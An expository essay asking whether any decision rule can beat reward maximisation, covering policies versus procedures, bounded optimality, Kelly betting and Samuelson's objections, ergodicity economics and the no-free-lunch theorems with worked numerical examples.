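# Can any decision rule do better than reward maximisation, and how could we tell?

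## Rewards, policies and decision rules

Reward maximisation is the rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected reward. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected reward of a choice is the average reward over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers mostly call the rule expected utility maximisation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces its formal version to Frank Ramsey (1931) and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947). The rule uses the decision maker's own probabilities, so it does not require omniscience, and a choice can be correct under the rule and still end badly.

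Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from rewards to make a series of choices, has the same aim. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject, Murphy (2025) treats the field's objective as one instance of expected utility maximisation. We can ask whether some other rule could do better in any of these fields, but we first need to define a few terms.

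### States, actions and rewards

*Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses a standard teaching example in which a person hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. The state is whatever in the situation affects what happens next, in this case the weather. She cannot see the day's weather in advance, only a forecast of "sunny", "cloudy" or "rainy", so the state is hidden and the forecast is an observation. (In chess both players can see the state, which is roughly the position on the board and whose turn it is.) An action is something she can do, which here is either taking the umbrella or leaving it.

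Suppose she gets a reward of 10 for a dry walk with free hands, 7 for a walk with the umbrella in any weather, and 0 for a soaking. Suppose also that it rains on 20% of days and she has not yet heard the forecast. Leaving the umbrella has an expected reward of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and taking it has an expected reward of 7. Leaving it therefore maximises expected reward, even though she gets soaked one day in five.

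Many problems go on for more than one step, and then the rewards need adding up. The usual way is to discount them. For a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Murphy describes two purposes for the discount factor γ. The first is to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, which works if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Without discounting, a stream of 1s and a stream of 2s would both add up to infinity, so their totals could not be used to rank them. The second is to give more weight to earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. γ can also be read as the probability that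 the process continues at each step, so that it stops with probability 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the process then lasts about ten steps on average.

The discount factor is part of the problem statement, so two people who use different factors can disagree about the best plan without either being mistaken.

### Acts, policies and decision rules

A policy specifies what to do, or with what probability to do it, after every possible history of observations. "Take the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy, and so is "always take it". With three forecasts and two choices after each, *Sequential Decisions* counts eight policies, not counting those that choose at random. If a problem involves several decisions, a policy must cover all of them. In another of the textbook's examples, someone may hear a report of a fire, decides whether to check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for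 help. There are 4 possible rules for checking and 256 for calling, so even this small problem has 1,024 policies.

A policy's expected reward is the sum of every reward that following it could produce, each multiplied by its probability. If the forecast is "rainy" one day in four, rain follows on four out of five of those days, and it never rains after the other two forecasts, then it still rains on 20% of days. Taking the umbrella only after a "rainy" forecast earns 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.25 on average, compared with 8 for never taking it and 7 for always taking it.

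A decision rule is more general than a policy. It is a method that yields a policy when someone supplies it with a decision problem. Reward maximisation is one such method. A cautious person might instead pick the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone short of time might go through the options and stop at the first that clears a preset level. (Statisticians often use "decision rule" for a function from observations to actions, which is a policy in the sense just given. The two usages are easy to mix up when reading across fields.)

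Acts, policies and decision rules need separate evaluation, because a verdict on one does not automatically apply to the others. Before she hears the forecast, taking the umbrella has a lower expected reward than leaving it, 7 against 8. After a "rainy" forecast, taking it is much better, 7 against 2. The better act changes because her information changes, and a policy specifies which act to take given the information she has.

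Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) describes a laboratory finding that makes the difference between acts and policies clearer. Experimenters showed people a random sequence in which one symbol came up 70% of the time and another 30%, and rewarded them for each correct prediction of the next symbol. Always predicting the more common symbol is right 70% of the time, but hardly anyone did that. Most people guessed each symbol about as often as it appeared, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Someone who correctly guesses the rarer symbol looks clever on that trial, but the policy of guessing this way earns fewer rewards over the whole run.

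A decision rule also differs from a policy in that it has to work on more than one problem. In the umbrella example with the good forecaster, the reward maximiser and the cautious person have the same policy, so that problem alone can't distinguish their rules. Both take the umbrella after "rainy" and leave it otherwise. Suppose instead that the forecaster is poor, and it rains on only one in five of the days forecast as "rainy". Leaving the umbrella after that forecast is then worth 8 and taking it 7, so the maximiser leaves it, while the cautious person still takes it to rule out a soaking.

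Moral philosophers have faced a version of this choice. Russell and Subramanian describe a shift from act utilitarianism, which judges individual acts, to rule utilitarianism, which judges general policies for acting. For machines, they propose going further and judging programs, because programs are what designers control.

### A problem with two states

The umbrella problem ends after one walk. The next problem is about as small as one can be while its choices still have lasting consequences. It has two states, nothing is random, the decision maker knows all the numbers, and the process runs for ever with a discount factor of 0.9.

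| State | Action | Reward now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | move | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | return | 0 | 1 |

A fixed policy is one that takes the same action every time the same state comes round. With two actions in each of two states there are four:

- stay in state 1, and stay in state 2;
- stay in state 1, and return from state 2;
- move from state 1, and stay in state 2;
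- move from state 1, and return from state 2.

The two policies that begin with "stay in state 1" produce identical behaviour for someone who starts in state 1, because that person never reaches state 2. They are still different policies, because a policy covers even situations that may never arise, and the difference would matter to anyone who started in state 2.

The example also shows why it can be hard to put a value on a single act. Choosing "move" in state 1 gives no immediate reward. If the decision maker then stays in state 2, it receives a reward of 2 at every later step. If it instead returns straight away and keeps going round, it never receives any reward. So "move" has no definite value until a policy specifies the acts that follow. Its value also depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 there would be no reason to leave state 1. At γ = 0.9 the later rewards count for something,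 and a short calculation shows whether they are enough to justify moving.

The decision maker does not have to use a fixed policy. They could stay in state 1 for three steps and then move, or toss a coin at every step, and there are infinitely many such plans. Comparing the four fixed policies does not rule out that one of these plans earns more than all four.

### Having the best policy and calculating it

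People use "reward maximisation" to refer to both a policy and a procedure. A reward-maximising policy has an expected reward in a particular problem at least as high as that of every other available policy. A reward-maximising procedure estimates the expected reward of each option and takes the option with the highest estimate. This procedure may not produce a reward-maximising policy, and other methods can produce one.

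Suppose a card on the front door reads "rainy: take it; otherwise: leave it". With the good forecaster, anyone who obeys the card follows the reward-maximising policy, even though the card mentions no probabilities or rewards. The card is a lookup table, a list that pairs each possible observation with an action. In principle, such a table could hold a policy for any problem with finitely many possible histories, though for most problems of interest it would be enormous. Russell and Subramanian build their theory on the distinction between the agent function, which maps everything an agent has observed to its next action, and the agent program, which produces the actions. Very different programs can implement the same function.

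The procedure can also miss the best policy. Suppose a gambler has two slot machines. Machine A pays 1 every time, while machine B pays 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Not knowing this, she tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far, which she uses as her estimate. Half the time, machine B pays nothing on its first trial, and she then plays machine A for ever. She estimated the wrong thing, because a full calculation would also count what a pull teaches her about the machines. However, that calculation is far harder to carry out.

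The difficulty of the calculation is itself a problem. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Under their definitions, doing nothing while the program computes counts as part of the agent's behaviour, so the policy it carries out is to make no move until the clock runs out.

Simon had drawn much the same distinction in economics. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the goal under the circumstances, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Which diet meets a list of nutritional requirements most cheaply is a substantive question, with the same answer whoever finds it, while how to find that diet is a procedural one. For some problems, the best answer is well defined but impractical to find. A travelling salesman could in principle find the shortest route through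 many cities by checking every route, but there are far too many to check. Simon argued that the salesman can instead use an efficient method for finding a good route.

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) restates the distinctions between three notions of rationality in modern terms. Perfect rationality requires only that an optimal agent function exist. Calculative rationality requires a program that can provably compute the optimal actions, however long that takes. Bounded optimality ranks the programs that a particular machine can run by the expected reward each one earns on that machine. By this last measure, a crude rule of thumb can do better than careful calculation. Such a result counts against reward maximisation as a procedure for choosing actions, but not as a standard for comparing programs, because the rule of thumb ranks higher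 only by earning more expected reward.

Disputes about reward maximisation often confuse the policy with the procedure, and sometimes add a further meaning. *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay about reinforcement learning, counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward internally or searching for it. The definition depends on how the agent would choose between the reward and the task, which a high score in training does not establish. Murphy's distinction between a policy and the algorithm that adjusts it helps here, because an algorithm that pushes towards higher reward may produce a policy that, like the card on the door, involves no calculation of reward.

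We therefore can't answer whether any decision rule does better than reward maximisation until we specify the standard, the rules being compared, the problems and what would count as proof. The standard matters because the cautious umbrella carrier earns less on average with the poor forecaster but never gets soaked. The set of rules matters because the perfect chess program wins only if programs that never finish in time are allowed to compete. The problems matter because two rules that make the same choices with one forecaster can make different choices with another. The kind of proof depends on the claim. One worked example is enough to show that a rule does better somewhere, but a proof that no rule does better must also cover rules that nobody has thought of yet.

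## What it means to beat reward maximisation

For any single problem, no available policy earns more expected reward than a reward-maximising one. This follows from the definition of a reward-maximising policy, which is an available policy whose expected reward is at least as high as that of every other available policy.

The proof is valid, but it is about as informative as the statement that nobody in a room is taller than the tallest person in it. It doesn't identify the best policy, show how to find it, or guarantee that one exists. For example, if someone may name any whole number and receive that number as her reward, no choice is best because she could always have named a larger number.

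The proof also does not cover reward-maximising procedures. The gambler with the two slot machines followed one, and she would have earned more on average by always playing machine B, even with no reason to choose it.

### The inclusion argument

A more substantial defence of maximisation is that a maximiser could have done whatever a rival did. Take a problem that has a best policy, and suppose that a rival rule produces a policy with more expected reward than the one the maximiser chose. The argument against this has five premises:

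1. The rival's policy was among those the maximiser could have chosen.
2. It would have earned her as much as it earned the rival, because rewards depend on what people do and not on how they came to do it.
3. Her beliefs are correct, so she knows the expected reward of each policy.
4. Comparing the policies costs her nothing.
5. The quantity on which the rival comes out ahead is the quantity she maximises.

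If all five premises hold and the rival's policy was worth more, the maximiser would have seen that and chosen it or something better. The rival therefore can't have earned more. The argument doesn't depend on how the rival rule works, so it also covers rules that nobody has invented yet. Anyone who claims to have a better rule must say which premise is false in their case.

### How the premises can fail

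Suppose a robot with no memory wakes up in one of two rooms that look the same and are equally likely. The exit is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and trying the wrong side leaves the robot where it was. It gets a reward of 1 if it ever gets out. If the robot must always respond to the same view in the same way, it can only go left every time or right every time. Either policy works in just one of the rooms, so its expected reward is ½. A robot that tosses a coin at every step eventually gets out of either room and earns 1. The first robot does worse because it has fewer policies to choose from, and giving it a coin removes the difference.

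Rewards can also depend on how someone decides. An opponent or a predictor might offer a bargain only to people it expects not to calculate. A maximiser who copies those people's actions then won't get the same reward.

Wrong beliefs are a more ordinary problem for a reward maximiser. If the umbrella carrier mistakes the poor forecaster for the good one, she takes her umbrella when the poor forecaster predicts rain and does worse than a neighbour who never carries one. Smaller errors in estimating rewards can also mislead a maximiser.

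The time spent calculating can make maximisation do worse than a rule of thumb. Suppose that careful calculation finds an option worth 10 but uses up time worth 2, while a rule of thumb finds an option worth 9. The person who calculates ends up with 8, which is less than the rule of thumb gives. A defender of maximisation can reply that thinking is also an action, so using the rule of thumb was the reward-maximising choice. Like Russell and Subramanian's ranking of programs, this reply defends maximisation as a standard for judging decisions but not as a procedure for making them, because working out how much to think also takes time.

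The only remaining premise is that both sides measure success in the same way. Some people reject this premise, which has led to a dispute about gambling and investment that has lasted since the 1950s.

### A better rule for every problem

"For every problem, some rule does better" is a much weaker claim than "a single rule does better in every problem". Suppose a prize worth 1 is behind either the left door or the right door, and someone who has no idea which tosses a coin to choose. Her expected reward is ½ wherever the prize is. For each position of the prize, some rule does better than tossing a coin, since "always go left" wins if the prize is on the left and "always go right" wins if it is on the right.

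No rule can earn more than ½ on average both when the prize is on the left and when it is on the right. A rule that goes left with probability p earns an average of p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, and these add up to 1. Once the doors are open, anyone can name a rule that would have done better, but nobody had the information needed to choose it in advance.

In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) studied how much a single all-purpose rule has to give up when someone sees offers one at a time, like a shopper going from store to store. She can stop and take the best offer so far or wait for another, but waiting reduces the value of whatever she ends up with. For each prior over the possible offers, some rule earns the most. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk looked for one rule that would earn a good fraction of that maximum under every prior, whatever offers had already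 come up. They found rules that guarantee at least half of that maximum when offers can take only two values, and at least a quarter in general. If offers have no upper limit, no rule can guarantee more than a quarter.

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule stops at random, and is more likely to stop the better the best offer so far is. It randomises because stopping for certain or waiting for certain could be a mistake, depending on whether much better offers are on the way. Under any prior, the rule earns no more than a maximiser who has that prior and can do the calculation. It can help someone who has the wrong prior or can't do the calculation, which Schlag and Zapechelnyuk describe as usually intractable.

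No rule does better than reward maximisation in every problem, because all rules tie when only one policy is available. A more serious claim would be that some rule dominates maximisation, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better.

### Twenty bets on a favourable coin

Suppose a coin comes up heads with probability 0.6. In each of 20 rounds, a gambler can bet any part of her wealth on heads at even odds. Her reward is her wealth at the end.

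Every unit she stakes gains 0.2 on average, so in the last round she maximises her expected wealth by staking everything. The same is true in every earlier round, because her expected final wealth is proportional to what she brings into the next round. Staking everything multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2 each round, and by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, over the whole game. But a single loss ruins her, and her chance of winning all 20 rounds is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If she does win them all, her wealth is multiplied by more than a million.

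Now suppose she stakes a fifth of her wealth each round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so her expected wealth grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04 per round, or about 2.2 over 20 rounds. The median result is 12 wins and 8 losses, which multiplies her wealth by 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or about 1.5.

| After 20 rounds | Stake everything | Stake a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth, as a multiple of the start | 38.3 | 2.2 |
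| Median wealth, as a multiple of the start | 0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of ruin | 0.99996 | 0 |
| Probability of ending with more than at the start | 0.00004 | 0.60 |
| Best possible multiple | 1,048,576 | 38.3 |

Even a gambler who stakes a fifth and wins all 20 rounds ends up with only what staking everything earns on average. Staking everything therefore gives far higher expected wealth than staking a fifth, though its median wealth is far lower. Neither result depends on a mistaken belief or a missing option. A maximiser of expected wealth could have staked a fifth, but she turned it down because its expected wealth is lower.

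### Kelly's rule and Breiman's theorems

Staking a fifth is the Kelly rule for this coin. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, was studying communication channels, and he imagined a gambler who gets early but unreliable news of results over a private wire. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth each time, then W wins and L losses multiply it by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L. Over a long run the share of wins settles at 0.6, so the logarithm of her wealth grows at an average rate per round of

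0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which gives growth of about 2% per round. Kelly concluded that, in a game that never ends, someone who bets this fraction will with probability one get and stay ahead of anyone who bets a different fixed fraction.

Kelly maximised the logarithm of the gambler's capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and he said this had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings instead. If the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the right stake would depend on how he weighed being broke against having a fortune. Kelly noted that he had compared his rule only with fixed ways of betting, and left open whether it was better than strategies that change over time.

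Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* largely filled that gap by allowing rivals to change their bets in response to everything that had happened so far. As the target fortune becomes very large, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. And if a rival's strategy doesn't become close to Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's grows without limit.

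Breiman also proved that a rival's fortune divided by the Kelly gambler's tends to a limit whose expected value is at most 1. The table is consistent with this, even though the all-in gambler's expected wealth after 20 rounds is more than 17 times the Kelly gambler's. In each round, the ratio of her wealth to the Kelly gambler's is multiplied by 2/1.2 with probability 0.6 and by zero otherwise, so its expected value stays at exactly 1. Her expected wealth comes from the one run in 27,000 where she wins every time, and the Kelly gambler also does well in that run, which keeps the ratio down.

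These theorems are about the long run, and Breiman noted that the best strategy is different when the goal is finite. A gambler who has 50 and needs 100 after one more toss has a 60% chance if she stakes everything and no chance if she stakes a fifth. Even in repeated play, the Kelly gambler needs roughly 1,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes a tenth of her wealth on our coin each round. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* also finds that the Kelly rule needs many plays to get ahead in risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, though a moderate number can be enough when risk is low.

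Other standards besides long-run growth also take account of risk. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* applies one to the same 60% coin, dividing the average growth rate by its standard deviation, a measure of how much growth varies. The best stake by this standard is zero.

### Samuelson's objection

In the opening of *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), the economist Paul Samuelson describes himself as someone who bets to suit his own taste for risk, and accepts that the Kelly gambler will very probably end up richer than he will. But he argues that being almost certain to end up richer does not make a strategy better.

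Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, gave a counterexample based on rewards proportional to a power of final wealth. If the reward is the square root of final wealth, staking a fraction f of wealth on our coin multiplies the expected reward by 0.6√(1 + f) + 0.4√(1 − f) each round. This factor is largest when f is 5/13, or about 38%. Over n rounds, the factor is raised to the power n, so the same stake is best for any number of rounds and does not approach the one-fifth stake that maximises the geometric mean.

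The two standards can differ widely. After 1,000 rounds, someone who stakes a fifth has about a 99.9% chance of being richer than someone who stakes 5/13. But the expected square root of wealth is about 100 times higher for the person who stakes 5/13, because in rare runs she becomes enormously rich. A more cautious gambler, whose reward is −1 divided by her wealth, would stake only about a tenth. Samuelson concluded that for all such rewards the Kelly rule is suboptimal over any number of rounds and never becomes a good approximation.

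The logarithm is the limiting case of this family as the power approaches zero, and *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) presents Kelly's rule in this way. A gambler whose reward is the logarithm of her wealth follows Kelly's rule because it maximises her expected reward. So the rule beats maximising expected wealth by some standards, but it is still a form of reward maximisation.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the Kelly rule as a practical tool while accepting that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, starting from a wealth of 1,000. With Kelly betting, the median final wealth was 17,269. Wealth ended above 100,000 in 166 runs, but 130 runs failed to finish ahead and the worst ended with 18. Betting half as much cut the median to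 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145.

Ziemba also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it reasonable to say that one portfolio "does better in the long run" than another if it is certain to overtake it eventually and stay ahead. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life needn't choose the portfolio that does better in this sense. Samuelson could have agreed with both statements, which suggests that much of the quarrel was about what "better" means.

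### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters has revived the argument under the name of ergodicity economics. A process is ergodic if the average over many people at one time equals the average for one person over a long time. Wealth that gamblers keep reinvesting isn't ergodic. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a gamble in which wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40% each round, with equal probability. If a gambler starts with 100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, or 5% growth per round, but three of the four are losses. Over time, almost everyone who keeps staking everything loses about 5% per round.

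The paper also tests PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on this game. The learned policies lost less than staking everything every time, but they still ended with less than they started with. Staking a quarter of one's wealth each time would have given positive growth, since a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125.

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Murray Gell-Mann argued against judging gambles by expected wealth and proposed using the growth rate of wealth over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) relates this to the usual theory. Maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising expected wealth if gains and losses add to wealth, and the same as maximising expected log wealth, as Kelly did, if they multiply it. Supporters see an advantage in deriving the reward from how wealth changes. *Distinguishing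 Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) criticises expected utility theory for giving no reason to choose one utility function over another.

Peters went further and claimed that standard economic theory assumes ergodicity without justification. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that expected utility theory makes no such assumption, because it applies even to a choice one person makes once. This reply seems right to the extent that the theory only ranks probability distributions over outcomes, since an expected reward can rank them even if no one ever receives that average.

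Doctor and colleagues also argued against using the growth rate as a standard. In their example, someone starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes that each run for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she is sure to end up with less than a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 each round, except that with probability 1 in 10,000 it multiplies it by 10^−200,000. Under B, she has a more than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth maximiser chooses A, though hardly anyone else would. The example uses an absurdly small number, but it shows that a logarithm can give almost unlimited weight to near-total losses, however unlikely they are.

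Some experimental evidence supports Peters. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues found that people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. Commenting on an early version, Doctor and colleagues objected that the analysis wrongly treated each of the 312 rounds as a separate gamble for real money, when only 10 random rounds counted towards payment. Multiplying is also harder to judge than adding, which could itself have made people more cautious. The results therefore show that people respond to the type of gamble, but are weaker evidence that they maximise growth.

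Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compared growth maximisation with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem, dividing money between a safe asset and a risky one. Maximising growth gives a single answer for the share to put in the risky asset. Expected utility theory divides that share by the investor's degree of risk aversion, so the two agree only when risk aversion equals 1, the case of logarithmic utility. Toda calls the growth approach pseudoscience because, he argues, it makes too few testable predictions. That seems too strong, since by his own account the predicted share is testable. His better point is that maximising growth can't by itself determine how much an investor should spend in each period of her life, because wealth grows fastest if she never spends anything.

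## Whether a large number of possible policies makes a better rule likely

Kelly's rule and growth maximisation are alternatives that people have thought of, but the number of possible policies is enormous and people have examined almost none of them. One could therefore argue that some unexamined policy probably does better than reward maximisation.

Both premises are true of most problems. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that each unexamined alternative has some chance of doing better. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, ten million alternatives have a 99.995% chance of including at least one that does better, and the argument works. If none has any chance, their number makes no difference. By definition, no policy available in a single problem can earn more expected reward than a reward-maximising one.

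The argument also draws a conclusion about rules from a premise about policies. A policy that nobody has examined may well earn more reward than every policy now in use. But anyone who found that policy and adopted it because it earns more reward would be maximising reward.

### How many policies there are

If a problem has S states and A actions in each state, it has A^S fixed policies, because each extra state multiplies the number by A. The problem with two states and two actions had 2² = 4. A problem with ten actions in each of 100 states has 10¹⁰⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

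The number of policies grows much faster if they can depend on history. Suppose the umbrella carrier hears one of three forecasts every morning for a week. If she responds only to that morning's forecast, and in the same way every day, she has 2³ = 8 policies. If she can also respond to earlier forecasts, there are 3 possible histories on the first morning, 9 on the second and 2,187 on the seventh, for a total of 3,279 over the week. She has two choices after each history, which gives 2³²⁷⁹ policies, or about 10⁹⁸⁷. If she can also toss coins to decide, there are infinitely many.

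But if she has the good forecaster, and each day's forecast and weather are independent of every other day's, the best of the 10⁹⁸⁷ policies earns the same as the best of the eight, 9.25 a day or 64.75 for the week. Monday's forecast has no bearing on whether it rains on Tuesday, so she gains nothing by taking it into account on Tuesday. This argument covers all 10⁹⁸⁷ policies without listing them, so it matters less than it seems that few have been examined individually.

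Even when the search is random, the number of possible policies barely affects the chance of finding one in the top 1%. If someone picks 1,000 policies at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, whether there are a million policies or 10⁹⁸⁷.

Even a policy in the top 1% may not be good enough. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, and only one opens it, so almost everything in the top 1% fails. One of the untried combinations is far better than anything tried so far, but a reward maximiser who doesn't know the combination can't pick it out, and neither can anyone else with the same information.

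### The best of many

We can illustrate how much a larger set of policies might help by assuming that their expected rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

| Number of draws | Average value of the best one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the value of the best draw by about 1.6, and going from a million to a billion raises it by only about 1.2. For large n, the best of n draws is roughly √(2 ln n), so even 10⁹⁸⁷ draws would give a best value of only about 67.

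Growth is this slow because extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. If the chance that a draw exceeds x were 1/x² for every x above 1, the best of 1,000 draws would average about 56 and the best of a million about 1,770. But the policies for a real problem aren't independent draws from any distribution. Many of them differ only after histories that hardly ever occur, so they earn almost the same. Rewards may also have a ceiling. For example, no umbrella policy can earn more than 70 in a week.

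Whatever the distribution, adding policies never lowers the best attainable expected reward and may raise it. A rival who can choose from a million policies will therefore often beat a maximiser who can choose from only a thousand, but this comparison is unfair in the same way as comparing the robot with a coin to the robot without one. If both can choose from the million and know what each policy is worth, the inclusion argument applies and the rival can at most match the maximiser. A larger set of policies may make more reward attainable, but it is no reason to think that another rule would earn more than maximisation given the same set.

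Reward maximisation does work less well as a procedure when there are more policies to compare. Comparing a million policies takes longer than comparing a thousand, and each extra estimate is another chance for an error to lead the maximiser to the wrong policy. The gambler with the slot machines could almost certainly find a better procedure, but we are confident of this because hers has a known flaw, and we would be just as confident if there were only three other ways to play.

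### The no-free-lunch theorems

Another argument considers the range of possible problems instead of possible policies. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if an algorithm does unusually well on one class of problems, it does worse on the remaining problems, by enough to offset the gain. People sometimes take this to show that no method of choosing is better than any other.

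The smallest case has two actions, left and right, each of which gives a reward of either 0 or 1. That makes four possible problems, and the decision maker doesn't know which one she faces.

| Reward for left, right | Choose left | Choose right | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

All rules do equally well if the four problems count equally. Going left more often gains as much in one problem as it loses in another, as with the prize behind one of two doors.

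Trying one action doesn't help her predict the other. If she goes left and gets 1, two problems remain possible, and going right gives 0 in one and 1 in the other. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point about learning in general, where a learner has to predict the answers to n questions with k possible answers each. It starts with a statistician who treats all kⁿ ways of answering them as equally likely. After she has seen m answers, the kⁿ⁻ᵐ ways that fit them are still equally likely. With ten yes-or-no questions, nine "yes" answers in a row would leave her thinking the tenth is as likely to be "no" as "yes".

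Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers algorithms that search for the lowest point of an unknown landscape. Averaged over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that heads downhill does no better than one that heads uphill. He also compares two scientists who choose between the same prediction methods. One uses cross-validation, which means testing each method on held-back data and keeping the most accurate. The other runs the same tests and keeps the least accurate. Averaged over everything that could be true, the two do equally well on new cases.

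This is consistent with reward maximisation. An even average over the four problems is the expected reward under a prior that gives each a probability of ¼. Under that prior, left and right both have an expected reward of ½, so any choice maximises expected reward.

The tie also depends on a restriction that doesn't apply to most everyday decisions. Wolpert's search algorithms get no credit for returning to a point they have already tried, a condition he calls crucial. Suppose the decision maker chooses twice in the same problem and can repeat her first choice. If she starts with left, stays if it pays and switches if it doesn't, she earns 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the four problems, an average of 1.25. Always going left averages 1, and switching after a win but staying after a loss averages 0.75. The first rule therefore beats the other two even when all four problems count equally, and a maximiser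 with the even prior would follow it. The gambler can also return to a slot machine that has paid well, so the theorems don't imply that all ways of playing the machines are equally good.

### Which problems are likely

Wolpert doesn't recommend treating all problems as equally likely. He uses the even average as a tool for finding out where an algorithm's advantage comes from. The main formula, in terms of expected performance, is

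expected performance = sum over all problems f of P(f) × (performance on f),

where P(f) is the probability of facing problem f. Everything about the world is in P(f), and everything about the algorithm is in its performance on each problem. An algorithm does well if it performs well on the problems that are likely to come up. Suppose the problem in which only right pays has a probability of 40%, and the other three have 20% each. Going right then earns 0.6 on average and going left earns 0.4.

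One objection is that real problems are nothing like a random sample of all possible ones. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) calls this objection fundamental, since the set of all functions is enormous and contains many unnatural ones that would never arise in practice. Wolpert accepts that real problems may be unevenly distributed, but points out that this doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. For example, suppose "neither pays" and "both pay" have probabilities of 40% each, and "only left pays" and "only right pays" have 10% each. This distribution is far from even, but left and right still earn ½ each on average.

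The tie remains here because the two problems with a single winning action are equally likely. In general, no algorithm has an advantage if all functions with the same histogram are equally probable (*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, 2016). The histogram records how many actions give each reward, but not which ones. So to prefer right to left, she needs to know more than how often actions are rewarded in general; she needs a reason to think that right is more likely to be the rewarded action.

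Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider the case where every function in some set is equally likely and all others are impossible. All algorithms then tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the rewards among the actions always gives another function in the set. Such sets are a negligible share of all sets. With eight actions that each pay 0 or 1, there are 256 functions and about 10⁷⁷ sets of functions, of which only 512 are closed under permutation. On its own, this small share is weak evidence that some algorithms are better than others, because nobody's problems come from a set drawn at random from all the sets. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation, which is more relevant.

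Some researchers look for an all-purpose prior instead. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* proposes one that gives more weight to functions that a short computer program can describe. Under this prior, some algorithms do better than others, though the paper proves that the advantage is fairly limited. Wolpert responds that such work assumes a particular prior, which his theorems allow. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also treats a preference for simple functions as a substantive assumption about the world, even when it is called Occam's razor. Which functions count as simple depends partly on the language used to describe them.

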